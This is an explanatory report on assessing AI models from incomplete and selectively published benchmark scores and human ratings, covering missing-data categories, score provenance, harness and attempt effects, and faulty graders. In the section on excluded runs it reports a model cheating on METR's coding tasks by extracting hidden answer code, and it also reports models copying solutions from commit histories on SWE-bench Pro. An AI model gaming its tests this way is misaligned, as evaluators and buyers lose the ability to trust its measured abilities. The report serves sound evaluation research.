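# Judging AI systems from sparse and selectively reported benchmark scores and human ratings

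## What benchmark scores and human ratings measure, and why missing ones matter

People judge AI models mostly by two kinds of published evidence, benchmark scores and human ratings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, chiefly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. For a human rating, a person grades a model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Developers advertise both scores and ratings when they release a model, and customers, investors and governments act on them.

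Both kinds of evidence have large gaps. A table of published scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, is called a score matrix, and most of its cells are empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports a matrix that was only 7.6% full before trimming. An empty cell may mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it and withheld the result. A reader who averages the available scores treats the two cases alike, and may end up ranking models by what their developers chose to publish.

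### How a benchmark score is made

A benchmark is a set of items, each a single task or question. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each one down into the phenomenon its makers wanted to measure, the task and the scoring metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A tester gives the model every problem, scores each final answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores. A model that gets 430 of 500 questions right scores 86%.

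Exact match is the most common scoring rule, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review use it at least in part. It requires questions with one right answer. For tasks without one, such as writing an essay or designing a website, benchmark makers use a second language model as judge (17.1% of the benchmarks, at least in part) or people (13.0%).

### How a human rating is made

Human raters can judge a model's answers in two ways. In single-answer grading, the rater marks each answer, often on a Likert scale (a short ordered scale, such as 1 for very poor to 5 for very good), and the model's rating is its average mark. In a pairwise vote, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses between them. The simplest summary of these votes is the share of comparisons a model wins, though public leaderboards use a more complex calculation.

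Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects pairwise votes from anyone who visits. The visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models picked by the site, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then votes for the first model, the second, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. The HUMAINE benchmark, presented in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), recruits participants from 22 demographic groups. Each participant picks a topic, sends the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then compares the models on five dimensions.

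The people who collect votes also decide which ones to keep. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents a dataset of 6,858 votes comparing pairs of AI-built websites. The dataset excludes ties and votes from users who spent less than one minute or more than ten minutes on the websites. These filters probably remove many careless votes, but excluding ties also removes the votes of people who looked carefully and found no difference.

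### Who uses the results, and for what

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the groups that act on benchmark scores and human ratings. Developers adjust their training in response to them. Customers use them to judge abilities they cannot check themselves, funders move capital towards high scorers, and journalists cover the movements. Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly either, so they rely on public scores, technical reports, audits and incident reports.

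Benchmark scores can carry legal weight in the European Union. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which assessors may establish with "indicators and benchmarks". The law also presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Under *Recital 111*, these benchmarks should strongly predict capability and risk. One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* proposes to identify high-impact models by condensing their results on a set of existing benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. A model with few published scores would be hard to place on such a measure without further testing.

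*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) advises financial firms to look beyond the results a supplier provides, because they may be selective or not comparable with another supplier's.

How much weight a benchmark score carries depends on the setting. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who work in research, product development or policy. All of them used scores to compare models. A poor score could end a project, but a good score was not enough to guarantee a launch, and one software developer had never seen a launch decision rest on a benchmark. Scores mattered more in academic research, where one team leader said that a paper will not get published if its method does not beat the benchmark. One policy researcher complained that comparisons between models did not show him what a model can do in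 absolute terms, which he needed to know. Because the sample was small and some participants were found through earlier interviewees, the study can show how people reason with scores but is weak evidence of how common each habit is.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

A single percentage can stand for three different quantities. The first is the observed score, the share of the test items that the model got right. For the earlier model with 430 right answers out of 500, this is 86%. The second is the expected score, the share it would get right on a much larger stock of similar items. The third is the property the reader cares about, such as reasoning ability or safety. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, calls such a property a "construct". Nobody can observe a construct directly, so testers try to measure it through items that depend on it.

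Estimating the expected score from the observed score is a sampling problem. If the 500 items were a random draw from the larger stock, the standard error would be √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for the expected score would run from about 83% to 89%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats this problem at length. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly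 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The interval above assumes that items were chosen by random sampling, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used it.

More items would narrow the interval but would not bring the expected score closer to the property. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular programming-tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. Their scores reflect memorized solutions, so a buyer who reads them as coding skill will be wrong. Bean and colleagues give a milder example, AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score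 would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. A group at Princeton University tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The results were consistent with field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and real outcomes for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). The group calls its findings preliminary, and they cover only a few benchmarks.

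Human ratings likewise involve three different things: the share of votes a model won, the share it would win among similar raters with similar prompts, and the quality the votes are supposed to reflect. Stanford AIMS Lab leaves open whether Chatbot Arena voters' preferences are a valid standard of model quality.

### Three kinds of missing data

When a score is missing, an analyst needs to find out why. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. In the notation below, R is the pattern of filled and empty cells in the score matrix, Y<sub>obs</sub> is the scores in the filled cells, Y<sub>mis</sub> is the scores that would fill the empty cells, and X is any other known facts, such as release dates.

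Scores are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the observed scores, the missing scores or the other recorded variables X: P(R | Y<sub>obs</sub>, Y<sub>mis</sub>, X) = P(R). Van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A benchmark example is a tester whose connection to the model drops at random, so a few answers never arrive. The tester loses information, but the remaining answers are still a fair sample.

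Scores are missing at random when, given the observed data, the probability that a score is missing does not depend on the missing values: P(R | Y<sub>obs</sub>, Y<sub>mis</sub>, X) = P(R | Y<sub>obs</sub>, X). Despite the name, such gaps can follow a strong pattern. For example, a laboratory might run a new benchmark on nearly all recent models and on a few older ones chosen at random. Older models would tend to score lower, so the plain average of the published scores would be too high for models as a whole. Among models of the same age, though, the gaps would be unrelated to the scores, so an analyst could correct the average by adjusting for age.

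Scores are "missing not at random" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. Van Buuren's weighing scale would produce such gaps if it failed more often with heavy objects. A developer produces them by running eight benchmarks, seeing three poor results and publishing only the other five.

Writers use these terms differently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and that later writers have given "missing at random" more than one meaning. Real gaps can also be hard to classify. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, where a model declines to answer, as a cause of both completely random and non-random gaps. The non-random label seems to fit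 better, because when a model refuses over the question's content, the answer is not missing by chance.

Which methods an analyst can trust depends on why scores are missing. Van Buuren notes that most simple fixes work only if data are missing completely at random. Modern methods generally assume the weaker condition, missing at random, as does an estimation method in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which looks for small sets of benchmarks that predict the rest. Public score matrices probably violate both conditions. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) classes them as missing not at random because a paper reports its method on a chosen subset of the standard datasets. Its attempt to measure the strength of that selection mostly failed, as 8 of 13 statistical fits gave impossibly extreme values. The published scores alone could not settle the matter because doing so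 would require the missing values. For data missing not at random, van Buuren recommends finding out more about why the values are missing or working through what-if scenarios.

### Two models and eight benchmarks

An invented example shows how much missing scores can matter. A buyer wants to compare two models on eight equally weighted benchmarks. Model A's developer has published five scores, and Model B's developer has published all eight. We assume for now that every published score is accurate.

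| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 80 |
| 2 | 78 | 75 |
| 3 | 74 | 72 |
| 4 | 70 | 68 |
| 5 | 66 | 64 |
| 6 | not published | 52 |
| 7 | not published | 48 |
| 8 | not published | 45 |
| Average of published scores | 74 | 63 |
| Average on benchmarks 1 to 5 | 74 | 71.8 |

On the plain averages, A leads by 11 points. But B's average includes three benchmarks on which B did much worse than on the rest, and A has no scores there. On the five benchmarks that both developers reported, A leads by 2.2 points. The apparent lead splits into two parts:

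74 − 63 = (74 − 71.8) + (71.8 − 63) = 2.2 + 8.8

The 2.2 points are A's lead over B on the same tests. The 8.8 points are the difference between B's average on five benchmarks and its average on all eight, and don't depend on A's scores. So four-fifths of A's apparent lead comes from which scores are missing. B's developer is in effect penalized for being open, because it could have raised B's plain average from 63 to 71.8 by withholding the three lowest scores.

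Whether A's 2.2-point lead would hold across all eight benchmarks depends on why three of its scores are missing. If the scores were lost by accident, the five shared benchmarks are a fair but rough guide. If A's developer skipped benchmarks 6 to 8 because they are hard for models in general, as B's scores suggest they are, the lead may still hold, provided it does not shrink on hard tests. If the developer ran all three and hid the results because A did badly, the 2.2 points overstate A's position, and A may even be behind. Estimating or bounding the missing scores can narrow the possibilities, but only with further assumptions.

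*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, applied the same remedy to real data. It lacked 232 outputs, or 1.15% of the total, all from 3 of its 18 models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, was missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. Rescoring only the scenarios that all 18 models had completed left the top and bottom of the ranking unchanged. Seven models in the middle changed rank, but none moved outside its published range of plausible ranks. Missing scores matter more for Model A, which lacks three of eight and loses most of its lead when the comparison is restricted to shared benchmarks.

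### The order of work

In the example, the published scores were accurate and the list of benchmarks was known. In practice, a reader can't count on either. Before averaging anything, the reader needs to find out which tests someone ran and who reported the results, because the reason a score is missing limits what anyone can do about it. The reader then needs to check how the tester produced each score. For ratings, the reader needs to check how the votes became a ranking and whether the raters could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

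Estimating the missing scores comes after these checks, because any errors in the scores used will carry over into the estimates. Most such estimates also assume that nobody withheld a result because of what it showed, so the next step is to test for selective reporting and work out how much it could be hiding. Safety results come last. They need separate treatment because a model with a good average over the tested cases may still fail badly in one that nobody tried.

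## Finding out what was tested and who reported it

An inventory is a table of all the tests that matter for a decision, including those with no published result. Readers should choose which tests to list before they look up any scores, because a list built from published scores will include only the tests whose results somebody chose to publish, and won't show which results are missing.

### Building the inventory

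The reader begins by listing the candidate models and the benchmarks relevant to the decision. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient notes might list HealthBench, which has 5,000 items, and FACTS Grounding, whose 1,719 items test whether an answer is supported by a document supplied with the question. Release pages for competing models are a good place to look for more. If three developers report a relevant benchmark and a fourth doesn't, the benchmark still belongs on the list.

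Each score needs a label giving the exact version of the benchmark. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a main set of 448 questions and a 198-question subset called Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, but some published scores cover only the 2,158 text questions, and others come from models that could use tools. Scores on different versions belong in separate columns.

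Model names are just as inconsistent. Public records list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) match such names to a single identifier. They also trace each score through up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. In their example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, within an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

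For every filled cell, the reader records the score, who published it, when, and a link to the source. The reader also records the test settings: the harness (the software that runs the test) and its version, the prompt, any tools, the output length limit, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Reuel and colleagues reproduce a record with much of this information. A company called Writer tested the model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond in April 2026, using version 0.3.0 of its own harness, and got 84.3%. Another record, for GPT-4o on Stanford University's HELM benchmark suite, lists the harness version as "unknown".

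If two sources give different scores, the reader should keep both. For every empty cell, the reader should write down the likely reason and the evidence for it.

### Why a cell is empty

| Reason | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | No sign of the benchmark in the developer's other releases |
| The developer ran it and withheld the result | The developer reported the benchmark for its earlier models, then stopped |
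| The benchmark is newer than the model | Release dates |
| The test costs too much | Long tasks, many items, and few scores from anyone |
| The tester could not get access | A private benchmark, or a model with restricted release |
| A score exists, but the collector missed or excluded it | The developer's own pages, and the collector's rules |

The first two reasons are the hardest to tell apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that the scores in a release are a small fraction of the evaluations that developers run. During development, researchers run the same benchmarks repeatedly to compare versions of a model. So when a popular, cheap benchmark is missing from a release, the developer has quite possibly run it. The missing score does not prove that the developer hid a bad result, because it may have tested only unfinished versions.

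Cost is a more believable reason for missing results from a university group than from a large laboratory, since a set of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Outsiders may also lack access to a test. For example, they cannot fill in other models' scores on Internal API IF Hard, OpenAI's in-house test of instruction following.

An analyst can adjust for the gaps that often arise because newer and older models were tested on different benchmarks, but not for a withheld bad score. The buyer from the earlier example therefore needs a likely reason for each of Model A's three missing scores. Suppose that benchmark 6 came out two months after Model A, that A's developer reported benchmark 7 for its previous model, and that benchmark 8 is expensive and few developers report it. The buyer would mark the cells "newer than the model", "possibly withheld" and "probably too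 costly". If the evidence didn't suggest a reason, "unknown" would be a better entry than a guess. The buyer should then ask A's developer about benchmark 7 first, because that score is the most likely to have been withheld. For benchmarks 6 and 8, it may be simpler to pay someone to run the tests.

### How sparse the public record is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built one of the most detailed public score matrices for BenchPress, their tool for predicting missing scores. They started with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from each model's release blog, system card, technical report and page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These sources usually compare the model with several competitors, so the researchers added those competitors to the list and repeated the process until no new models appeared. They then filled some remaining gaps with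 independent results from six sources, including LMArena and Epoch AI.

The result, in May 2026, was the 7.6%-full matrix mentioned earlier, with 188 models and 316 benchmarks. To get a denser table, the researchers merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, then kept only models with scores on at least 15 benchmarks and benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models. The table below compares the result with a stricter filter, a later edition and the much larger database behind Evaluation Cards. We calculated the 4.3% and 1.4% fill rates from the published counts.

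| Collection | Models | Benchmarks | Filled cells | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, May 2026, unfiltered | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| The same, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| The same, strictest usable filter | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
| August 2026, unfiltered | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
| August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |
| Reuel and colleagues, June 2026 | 5,816 | 635 | 49,865 | 1.4% |

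The share of cells that are filled, or fill rate, depends heavily on what the collector chose to list. Between May and August, the number of scores in the BenchPress data nearly doubled, but the fill rate fell from 7.6% to 4.3% because the number of cells more than tripled. A new benchmark reported for a single model adds one score and hundreds of empty cells. So a low fill rate alone doesn't show that developers are hiding results.

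Filtering removed 97 of the 181 models that remained after merging, namely those with few scores or with scores on rarely used benchmarks. The findings from the filtered table therefore apply best to widely tested models, and a buyer considering a little-known model should be careful about relying on them.

The fill rate of the reader's own inventory is more useful than any of these. The buyer comparing Models A and B has 13 of 16 scores, or 81%, far higher than in any row of the table, but the three missing scores still accounted for most of A's apparent lead.

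### Who published the scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that roughly half of their scores come from outside the model's own provider, but also that roughly four in five come from "the model provider's own materials". These figures seem at first to conflict, because if both phrases referred to the same source, at most about a fifth of the scores could come from outside.

Rivals' comparison tables probably explain the difference. When a developer releases a model, it often prints competitors' scores next to its own, and the researchers collected those too. If the "four in five" covers scores published by any AI developer, whoever made the model, then about 50% of the scores would come from the model's own developer, 30% from rival developers, and 20% from leaderboards and other collectors. The last two groups make up the half from outside. The researchers do not give this breakdown, so it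 is an inference, but anyone could check it because each score in the released data links to its source.

If the inference is right, half of the scores are third-party results in the usual sense, but only about a fifth come from anyone other than an AI developer. A score in a rival's table can be a poor check on the original claim. The rival may have copied it from the first developer's release, and then it adds no evidence. If the rival ran the test itself, it had a reason not to search hard for the settings that suit a competitor's model. An inventory should therefore list separately the scores reported by the model's developer, rival developers, the benchmark's maker and everyone else.

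Leaderboards are not always independent either. Epoch AI, a research organization, runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from official leaderboards. For those scores, it relies on the benchmark's makers to verify submitted results.

Collectors also have to choose between conflicting scores, and their rules can favor high ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the release blog, then the system card, the technical report and the Hugging Face page, with leaderboards last. They therefore use a developer's figure over a leaderboard's whenever both exist, though they acknowledge that developers' figures may be optimistic. Independent testers may also cover more cells than the 20% suggests, because a score that both sources publish counts as the developer's. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, to capture the upper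 end of what the model can do. That suits a study of peak ability, but a buyer who will use cheaper settings should expect lower performance.

A model's listed score can depend heavily on which source a table uses. The claimed GPQA Diamond score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. A table that gives priority to the release blog would show only the 65%. The BenchPress data avoids this problem by also keeping the scores it didn't choose as the main ones. Its August edition has 2,756 of these alongside the 8,713 main scores.

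### An audit of 102,000 results

Reuel and colleagues combined results from leaderboards, common harnesses and direct contributions into one database. On June 4, 2026, it held about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. The researchers used it to count how many scores had a second source and how many came with enough detail to repeat the test.

Of 49,865 distinct pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, which leaves about 900 that a reader can cross-check. These seem to cluster on popular benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 166 of the 401 models had results from at least two organizations. If "party" and "organization" mean the same thing in these counts, MMLU-Pro accounts for nearly a fifth of the pairs that a reader can cross-check.

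When only one party reports a result, that party is usually not the developer. Reporting by the developer alone was most common on benchmarks for AI agents, at 15.1%, and on general benchmarks, at 12.5%. For GPT-5, 87% of the results in the Evaluation Cards database came from third parties. That database draws largely on leaderboards and harness records, while BenchPress started from release pages and got most of its scores from developers' materials. We can't tell from either dataset what share of all public scores comes from developers.

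The second headline figure concerns missing settings. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the results, 96.5% had at least one required field empty. The required fields were the temperature and the limit on output length, plus the evaluation plan and its limits for agent benchmarks. The output limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Even a complete entry may not be enough to reproduce the score, because the check does not cover random seeds or hardware.

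On 180 pairs with both developer and third-party results, developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic fields filled on average, against 16.6% for third parties. The zero seems to understate what developers publish, since the example record that Zeng and Papailiopoulos print for GPT-5.2 links to OpenAI's release page and lists a reasoning effort and a sampling method. Part of the gap may come from published details that the database missed, so a reader who finds an empty field can check the original source before blaming the publisher.

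The researchers found 181 groups in which several organizations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. The researchers also report that only 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters showed such a difference, but that percentage is out of about 900 pairs, most of which had no comparable scores and so could not have shown a disagreement. The 7.2% is therefore too low as an estimate of how often testers disagree, and the 51.9% comes from a small and unusual sample.

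Some of those differences are probably due to chance. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so two runs that differ by two correct answers are 6.7 percentage points apart. Other differences are too large to be due to chance. Three organizations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Other disagreements may arise because the scores are for different models or benchmarks. The software that matches names was right for 98.3% of models in a hand-checked sample, but for only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. It can create a false disagreement by merging two different benchmarks, or hide that two organizations tested the same thing by splitting one benchmark in two. The largest gap the researchers mention is on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported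 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organizations may well have tested different models.

The database includes only results that people contributed or software collected, and the researchers expect the missing results to differ systematically from these. It covers only language models, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. The percentages therefore describe this collection and can't be assumed to hold for AI testing in general.

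### What reporting schemes ask for

Several groups have proposed standard forms for publishing results. Every Eval Ever, which supplied the results for the audit, is a shared format with a public repository. Its records list the tester, the harness, the dataset, the metric and the model's settings. They also show whether the tester is the developer, a third party or a collaboration between the two, although testers report this themselves.

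Evaluation Cards adds information about the benchmark, such as its goals, intended uses and known limitations. It shows policymakers a plain-language summary and gives researchers the detailed settings. Reuel and colleagues based it on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations. According to a comparison by Reuel and colleagues, EvalCards, a separate proposal, covers part of what a published evaluation should disclose but has no format for the results of individual runs.

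It is difficult to get people to fill in these forms, and similar documentation has not caught on in the past, so Evaluation Cards uses software to extract most of its information from existing sources. The typical benchmark still has only three of the 28 fields filled (10.7%), mainly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description in the database. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. The low typical figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the benchmarks' makers documented their work.

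None of these schemes can show a result that nobody published. If Model A's developer filled in every field for its five published benchmarks, its records would look complete without mentioning the other three. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out decisions made before or during testing, because asking for information with no public record would discourage people from taking part. They also warn that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation.

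Preregistration could expose some of the missing results. A developer would publish a list of planned tests before running them, and readers could compare it with the scores that appeared later. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but that field is empty for every benchmark in the database. A plan would be hard to trust if the developer had already run the same benchmarks during training and knew roughly what to expect.

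A simpler request is for the developer to say which benchmarks it ran from a list someone else chose. The developer could keep some scores private, but the buyer would at least know whether Model A has a hidden score on benchmark 7.

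## Checking how a single benchmark score was produced

The buyer from the earlier example now has 13 published scores for Models A and B, and needs to check each one before averaging them. Most scores are a number of successes divided by a number of tries, and the tester's choices affect both numbers. A reader can check six things in order: the benchmark version and the items included, the harness and tools, the number of attempts, any excluded runs, the grader, and the sample size. If a report omits any of these, the reader should consider how much another reasonable choice could change the score.

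### Version and items

The buyer's inventory already records each score's version and subset. Mixing up subsets would matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the model GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 7.8% on the benchmark, but 13.3% on the public games with the official harness.

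The report should also give the number of items. Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that some are missing. One run on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 can score 90.0% or 93.3% but nothing in between. If the reported score is 92%, it must be an average over several runs, or the tester must have used a different number of problems, and the report should specify which.

### Harness and tools

The harness controls what a model sees at each step and what it can remember from earlier ones. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores on the benchmark's semi-private games at six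 levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is at least 35.9 points at every level. The model played the same set of games both times, so an unlucky choice of games can't explain the gap. The 99.9% is also the highest of six results, and picking the highest adds a small upward bias.

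OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

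ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with features its developer built for it. A buyer who will use those features learns more from the Provider Adapter score. But comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. OpenAI put the 99.9% at the top of its launch page, and *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gap of 92 points, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

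Readers should also check which tools the model could use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If a report says only "with tools", readers can't tell whether the model could have done this. If developers used different setups, readers can look for an outside tester that ran every model the same way, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

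### Number of attempts

Some scores count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a score from Astra's launch of 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. If a model has a 0.7 probability of solving each item on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 99.2%. So the single-attempt score could be 70%, or it could be 99.2% if the model always solves the same items and always fails the rest. A buyer whose staff will use the first answer needs the single-attempt score.

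Averaging several attempts, by contrast, reduces noise without raising the expected score. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analyzing evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where item difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per item cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

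### Excluded runs

Runs can crash, time out or break the rules, and the tester has to decide how to count them. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

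Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reported Sol's time horizon under three rules for scoring cheating attempts. The standard rule, which counts them as failures, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

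The second and third estimates both lie outside the first one's interval, so the choice of rule changed the result by more than the sampling error METR had calculated for its standard method. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon. In the terms used earlier, these runs were not missing at random. One advantage of the standard rule is that METR adopted it before seeing Sol's results. But the 11.3-hour estimate depends on catching the cheating, since any exploit that METR missed would count as a success. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

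Most reports give only one figure, but a reader can still check whether the number of scored runs equals the number of items times the attempts per item, and whether the report has a rule for crashes, refusals and cheating. If runs are missing and the report gives no rule, counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives the range of possible scores.

### The grader

A faulty grader can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from real software projects. The model changes a project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) and withdrew the recommendation in July, when it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

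OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it reached that figure. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so either count could be too low.

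Some tests required details that weren't in the prompt, and some prompts were incomplete or misleading. These faults mostly lower scores. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed, which raises scores.

The highest pass rate OpenAI mentions is 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. On the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If it passed all 249 broken tasks, its score on the sound tasks is 338 out of 482, or 70%. If all its failures were on broken tasks, its score on the sound ones is 100%. To narrow that range, a reader would need the result on each task and the list of broken ones.

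### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Faulty tasks are common well beyond SWE-bench Pro. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (May 2026) used AI agents to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent downloads the benchmark and gathers each task's instructions, files, tests and reference answer. A second agent inspects these for unclear instructions, a computing environment that lacks something the task needs, and a wrong or unfair grader.

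The second agent rates severity by imagining five experienced developers who see only the prompt. If most of them could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept, the task has no fault, however hard it is. A minor fault is a gap that a competent developer could close with some work, and a major fault is one that no expertise could make up for. The agents found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults affected 13.2% of tasks in mathematics but 42.2% in safety benchmarks, which often rely on more complicated graders.

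The audit sometimes reports faults that aren't there and sometimes misses real ones. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the audit found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. The share of tasks judged broken also depends on whether minor faults count. On SWE-bench Pro, the audit found major faults in 85 tasks (11.6%) and only minor ones in another 142. Counting both gives 31%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

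For some benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also gave the agent recordings of models attempting the tasks, and then recalculated public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. Three systems on SWE-bench Verified show what happened:

| System | All tasks | Without major faults | Without any faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent + Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
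| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
| Warp | 75.6% (11th) | 79.7% (15th) | 88.3% (4th) |

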